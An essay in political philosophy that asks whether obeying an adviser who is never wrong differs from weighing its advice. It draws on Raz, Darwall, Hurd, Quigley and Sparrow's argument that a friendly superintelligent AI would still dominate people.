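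An adviser that was never wrong about what a person should do would also have to count the value of that person choosing for herself. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, imagine a teacher who knows everything about what is best for an adult student. The teacher would often tell him that he ought to make his own mistakes or creative decisions. If the student then pretended that the teacher had been nudging him towards one option, he would be acting in bad faith.

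If the adviser nevertheless named a husband, it would have no authority in the matter under Raz's condition, so the woman could refuse without disobeying anyone. But if she knew that the adviser was never wrong about what she should do, all things considered, its advice would be conclusive evidence that she should marry the man, even allowing for the value of choosing by herself. Oddly, she would then have more reason to give way to an adviser than to a commander. It is more natural to conclude that an adviser who is never wrong would seldom name anyone.

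### Two equally good options

If a shopkeeper is choosing between two equally good ovens, an adviser that is never wrong can only tell her that either will do. A commander can order her to buy the gas one, and if she obeys, she settles a choice that the evidence leaves open.

This doesn't yet give obedience an advantage, because she could have tossed a coin. It doesn't give the commander authority on Raz's theory either, because obeying wouldn't help her follow her own reasons any better than choosing for herself would. A command might help her if she were stuck, but an adviser could tell her to stop comparing ovens and toss a coin.

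Ties matter when several people have to choose the same thing. McMyler (2014), in *Theoretical Anarchism*, develops a point from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a group lets one member decide which side of the road to use and she picks the right, her decision makes driving on the right correct, whereas nobody can make it true that the climate is warming by saying so. McMyler adds that this holds only for some practical authorities. An arbitrator ruling on whether somebody broke a contract, for example, is trying to find an answer that already exists.

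Before the group decides which side of the road to use, a never-wrong adviser can't truthfully say that people ought to drive on the right. It could predict that most of them will. But if everybody is waiting to act on the prediction, predicting the left would have come true as well. Such a prediction works as a directive, much as the paired instructions to two aircraft do. So there is a practical difference here, but it doesn't depend on the adviser's accuracy, because a group that trusted a coin would coordinate just as well.

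Accuracy doesn't remove the difference between obeying and taking advice for general rules either. A speed limit or a filing deadline has to be simple enough for many people to use, so even the best possible rule will give the wrong result in unusual cases, and some people will have reason to break it. Obeying the adviser and taking its advice amount to the same thing only if it judges each case separately.

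### Who can complain

A shopkeeper who ignores a never-wrong adviser and loses money has been foolish, but it isn't clear that she has wronged anybody. The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses a similar case against Raz, quoted in McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011). Darwall has reasons to save for his retirement, and he imagines that he would do best to simply follow a financial expert's directives. Raz's normal justification thesis seems to give the expert authority over him, yet he finds it obvious that she has no right to his obedience. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority, because real authority makes people accountable for doing what it demands.

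Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority, but denies that the example counts against his view. Suppose she tells Darwall which pension fund to choose, and he believes her because she is an expert. He then knows as well as she does which fund to choose. Since she no longer knows better than he does, the normal justification thesis isn't satisfied, and she has authority only over what he should believe.

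McBride draws from this reply the general principle that if an instruction leaves both people knowing the same thing about a matter, the normal justification thesis isn't satisfied for that matter. Each new instruction has the same effect, so an expert never gains practical authority, however many good instructions she gives. Raz's standard exceptions are instructions that coordinate people or settle where a vague boundary lies, which are correct partly because somebody gave them.

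McBride acknowledges that some readers would see this reply as a concession, though he doesn't think Raz meant it as one. If the only reason to do what the adviser who is never wrong tells people is that it knows best, then Raz himself counts it as an adviser, and its advice doesn't become an order however accurate it is. Raz and Hurd agree on this. The reply seems to apply equally to the manager who orders a bookkeeper to pay a certain total, because once the bookkeeper believes that the total is right, she knows what to pay.

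Raz's reply works less well for someone whose trouble is willpower. Star and Delmas describe a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline, and the coach orders him to get up at seven. The man presumably already knows he should get up, but he may do better by treating the order as binding. Star and Delmas think it does bind him, at least in the sense that he would be imprudent to ignore it. Darwall thinks that an alarm clock with a recorded order to get up might produce the same benefit, and that it plainly has no authority. Star and Delmas are willing to accept that the clock might have authority.

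They also consider a stranger who has secretly gathered accurate information about someone and arrives with a life-changing instruction. If the stranger seems to have less authority than the coach, they say, this may be because people have good grounds to trust a coach they hired but not a stranger. That explanation fails if both are never wrong and everybody knows it. There is still a difference, because the man made an agreement with the coach. He may owe her an apology for staying in bed after she has driven across town, but he owes the stranger nothing for ignoring his instruction.

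So the difference between obeying and taking advice is moral. It concerns who may complain, who should apologise and whom others may blame, and it depends on agreements and relationships that accuracy doesn't create. Star and Delmas argue that their dispute with Darwall is not just about words, because all sides are trying to explain the ordinary concept of authority. But if an adviser is known to be always right and nobody has promised to follow it, they have little left to disagree about except whether to call it an authority.

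### Being right and being in charge

In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams gives the example of strangers who tell smokers in the street to stop smoking. A common response is to ask the strangers who they think they are, though they may well be right. Adams argues that it is often rational to defer to people who have no standing to demand deference. On his account, a command claims a position above the hearer, and being right doesn't put anyone in that position.

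Himma argues that if people can get the benefits of someone's directives by giving them great weight, they shouldn't let the directives replace their own judgment, because they would lose some autonomy and gain nothing. But he says that if a person knows an authority is infallible about her interests and always sincerely directs what is best for her, she might be justified in letting its directives replace her judgment, because second-guessing them is very likely to do harm.

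By his own principle, though, this exception applies only to people who weigh badly. The shopkeeper loses nothing by weighing a never-wrong adviser's word if she gives it the weight it deserves, because her adviser's word will then always settle the matter. If she knows she tends to trust a hunch over the best evidence, she has a reason to adopt a rule against second-guessing, which she can drop if her habits improve.

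Himma asks what would justify a person in accepting an authority. Whether the authority may command her or make her comply is a further question. In the full title of his article, he denies that being smarter gives anyone that right, and he argues that the normal justification thesis also fails as an account of when a state is morally legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that people should be in charge because they know better. In his work on democracy, he argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

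The thought experiment removes that disagreement by assuming that everybody knows the adviser is never wrong, but this doesn't give the adviser the right to rule. Suppose the adviser says that everyone in a valley should leave before a flood. Those who obey and those who take advice all go, but one old man stays because he would rather die at home. The adviser may even be right that the man is making a mistake. Knowing this gives other people a reason to plead with him, but it isn't obvious that it permits them to carry him out.

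The expert's best reply is that being right sometimes justifies force. If the old man's presence would draw rescuers into the flood, the police may be entitled to remove him. Star and Delmas quote an example in which Raz supposes that he is allowed to knock out people with dangerous diseases and lock them up to protect the public. Raz adds that he wouldn't be exercising authority over them. In both cases, the danger to others would justify the force even if nobody had issued an order.

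This difference is also moral, though it isn't visible while everybody cooperates. It also affects who may give the adviser its powers. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain why they have authority. If he is right, citizens could have a complaint against a government that replaced their parliament with a never-wrong adviser, even if every law were at least as good as before.

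### Where the reason comes from

McMyler describes philosophical anarchists as people who treat the directives of those in power as "merely reliable indicators", like readings from an instrument. An adviser who is never wrong would be a perfect indicator, but it would still only reveal reasons. The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes revealing a reason from two other ways of giving one. One is to change a relevant fact, as when a grocer raises the price of milk and so gives shoppers who already want to save money a reason to buy less of it. The other is to make a request or give an order, intending one's own say-so to be a reason.

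The difference between obeying and taking advice is surprisingly hard to observe when the adviser is never wrong. Its word even seems to give a content-independent reason, one that would have held whatever it had said. If it had told the shopkeeper not to stock the kettles, she ought not to have stocked them, since it is never wrong. But it would have said this only because the kettles were a bad buy, whereas a commander's order is supposed to make the act right. This is the old puzzle about God and goodness, which Hurd used against Raz.

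The difference between obeying and taking advice shows when a message is lost. If the adviser's letter about the kettles never arrives, the kettles are still as good or bad a buy as they were. If a commander's letter never arrives, it is doubtful that she has any duty to carry out the order. She will behave the same way in both cases, because she doesn't know about either letter.

This difference concerns why an act is right, not which act is right. Of the differences considered here, it comes closest to being only descriptive, and someone who thinks it is merely verbal can object that a distinction that doesn't change what anyone does is pointless. But it does affect what a person can usefully ask. A patient who has taken advice can ask the physician why the diet works, and the answer will be the real reason for following it. If a directive rests on say-so alone, there is no further reason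 to give.

### A kind master

Robert Sparrow's objection to a perfectly benevolent superior does not depend on its making mistakes. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) begins with AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that computers might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Many researchers who worry about superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people in almost every kind of thinking, want to make sure that it will be friendly, but Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets.

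On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. A slave is therefore unfree even if his master never gives an order. Interference isn't arbitrary if it has to track people's interests as they see them, which requires that they can effectively contest it. So a superintelligent AI that nobody could resist would dominate people even if it always acted for their good.

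Sparrow considers the strongest version of the objection to his view, in which the AI is guaranteed never to want to act against humanity. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas about freedom to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI unable to act against their interests would leave them free, and he doubts that anybody could build one. Permanently fixing the AI's motives would also be dangerous if it had slightly misunderstood people's interests.

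If an AI will certainly never want to interfere with people, the worry that it could "if it wanted to" makes more sense as a worry about its power than about its motives. An AI that controls the electricity supply can interfere, even if it calls everything it tells people advice, whereas an adviser that can only answer questions, and that people can stop consulting whenever they like, doesn't interfere with anyone.

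But advice can carry power too. If nobody can check the adviser's answers and everybody acts on them, the adviser could get people to do what it wanted with a single false answer. In the thought experiment this never happens, but on Pettit's account what matters is that it could. Treating the answers as evidence wouldn't protect people, because they would find the false answer as convincing as the true ones. They would be safer if they could consult other advisers and refuse advice without a penalty. Commands usually come with penalties, so a commander is more likely than an adviser to dominate people, but calling something a command or advice doesn't settle whether it involves domination.

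The difference Sparrow describes is moral, but it might have practical effects. He thinks people who depended on a superior's goodwill would try to please it and find it harder to make plans. People who were certain it was benevolent would have no reason to try to please it or to find planning harder, so only the moral complaint is left in the pure thought experiment.

### Habits of obedience and epistemic heed

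Some philosophers look for a position between obeying and weighing each piece of advice. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, starts from cases like the kettles. During a pandemic, a government has sensibly divided its territory into districts and banned travel between them. A woman lives near a boundary, and a few streets away on the other side, somebody she loves is seriously ill and can't get proper care. She isn't an expert on pandemics, and the government generally knows better than she does. But it had to draw the line somewhere, and its expertise has little bearing on whether she should cross the boundary to help.

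Quigley calls what she has accidental expertise. Raz lets people exclude subjects they know well from an authority's power, but nobody can list in advance the odd situations when she will happen to know better. To find out whether she is in one, she has to think about the merits of the particular rule, and she isn't supposed to act on that thinking.

He proposes that people obey out of habit instead. A commuter drives home without thinking about the route until she sees roadworks, and then she thinks about it freely. A habit of obeying the law would work in the same way. People would ordinarily comply automatically, but when something surprising made them think, they could consider any reason. They would also have some reason to comply, whatever the particular law required, to keep up a good habit.

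With the shopkeeper's 90 percent adviser, this habit falls between the other two policies. If half of the 14 disagreements she should act on seem odd enough to make her stop and think, she departs from the advice about seven times and gets between 902 and 903 decisions right. She gives up two or three right answers and saves the time she would have spent on the rest. With a never-wrong adviser that judges each case separately, stopping to think only wastes her time, because she reaches the answer the adviser gave her. The travel ban wouldn't arise either, because the adviser would tell the woman to go.

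Quigley thinks it doesn't matter much whether a person with this habit is obeying. He quotes Robert Paul Wolff's view that to obey is to do what someone tells you because he tells you. Habitual compliance hardly fits this definition, since the person isn't acting on any reason she has in mind at the time. Quigley allows that his account may amount to scepticism about authority, but he hopes that a weaker notion of authority still deserves the name.

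The other middle position, "epistemic heed", is a proposal for dealing with advice from a superintelligence. Its supporters worry that people who hand over their decisions will lose their practical wisdom, because good judgment takes practice. But they also accept that ignoring a much better judge leads to avoidable harm. They propose that people first use their own judgment as fully as they can, then compare their answer with the AI's and try to understand the AI's reasoning. Where the answers differ, people should treat the disagreement as a chance to learn, and should tend to go with the AI when it is clearly superior.

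One objection is that this wastes effort, since the final decision will be the same. Supporters reply that people walk or jog to places they could reach faster by car, because speed isn't all they want. Over a year in the shop, someone who practised epistemic heed with a 96 percent adviser would form 1,000 opinions of her own and act on none that differed from the adviser's. She would make the same decisions as somebody who simply obeyed, but she would probably know more about her trade.

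That is a practical benefit if the adviser might one day fail, because she will be better able to notice. If it is never wrong, she doesn't need to catch its mistakes, and the effort is worthwhile only if exercising judgment is good in itself. The proposal also asks her to understand the adviser's reasons, which a wide checking gap may make impossible. She would then be comparing her own answer with an unexplained verdict, and might learn little except that she was wrong.

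### Moral questions

The shopkeeper will find out which products sell, but no such result can show that an adviser was right to tell somebody to break a promise to a dying friend. Star and Delmas point out that even on less painful questions, people are rarely in a good position to know what would improve another adult's life, partly because they disagree about what well-being is.

A person could test a moral adviser on questions whose answers she is sure of, such as whether it is wrong to torture an animal for fun. But these are like the short sums that Hurd's calculator always gets right. On disputed questions, she has no independent answer to check the adviser's against. If it disagrees with her about euthanasia, she could conclude either that it is wiser than she is or that it is mistaken, and later events may never show which is true.

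The factual parts of a moral question are easier to check. An adviser that accurately predicts how patients, families and doctors will behave under a euthanasia law has earned trust on such facts, and many moral disagreements depend on them. But its accuracy doesn't show that it is right about how much weight to give a patient's wish to die.

Hurd faces the same difficulty with laws. She suggests that if a majority is more likely than an individual to be right about what morality requires, people have every reason to treat its opinion as evidence. But she says it would take a good deal of work to show that majorities are more likely to be right, and she doesn't claim anyone would succeed.

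An adviser could also give arguments. If a person follows an argument and finds it convincing, she can act on the argument itself, as a reader who follows a proof can accept the theorem without trusting its author. If she can't follow the argument, it doesn't help her judge the adviser. But suppose that on 20 occasions the adviser has pointed out a consideration that she had missed and that, after much thought, she agreed was important. If it then gives a verdict without an explanation, she has some reason to think it has again noticed something she hasn't. This evidence is weaker than it seems if the adviser is very persuasive, since the adviser could also have won her agreement when it was wrong.

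At best, this shows that the adviser is probably a better judge than she is on questions like those 20. The argument that obeying and weighing lead to the same act depended on an adviser that was more reliable than the shopkeeper even on the products she knew best, and she could compare the two because sales had shown how often each was right. Nobody has such a record for moral judgment. A person can't say whether she is right about the duties of friendship 75 or 95 percent of the time, so she can't tell when an adviser has become more reliable than she is. If she treats its advice as evidence, she should still keep to her own judgment on the moral questions she is surest about, while someone who obeyed it would not.

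Following a good moral adviser may also fail to achieve what the situation calls for. If a never-wrong adviser told a man that he owed his sister an apology, and he apologised only because of that, she would probably feel that he hadn't understood what he did to her. The same would be true if a judge had ordered him to apologise. An adviser that knew what she needed would have to help him see what he had done wrong. If it succeeded, he could apologise for that reason, without relying on the adviser's word.
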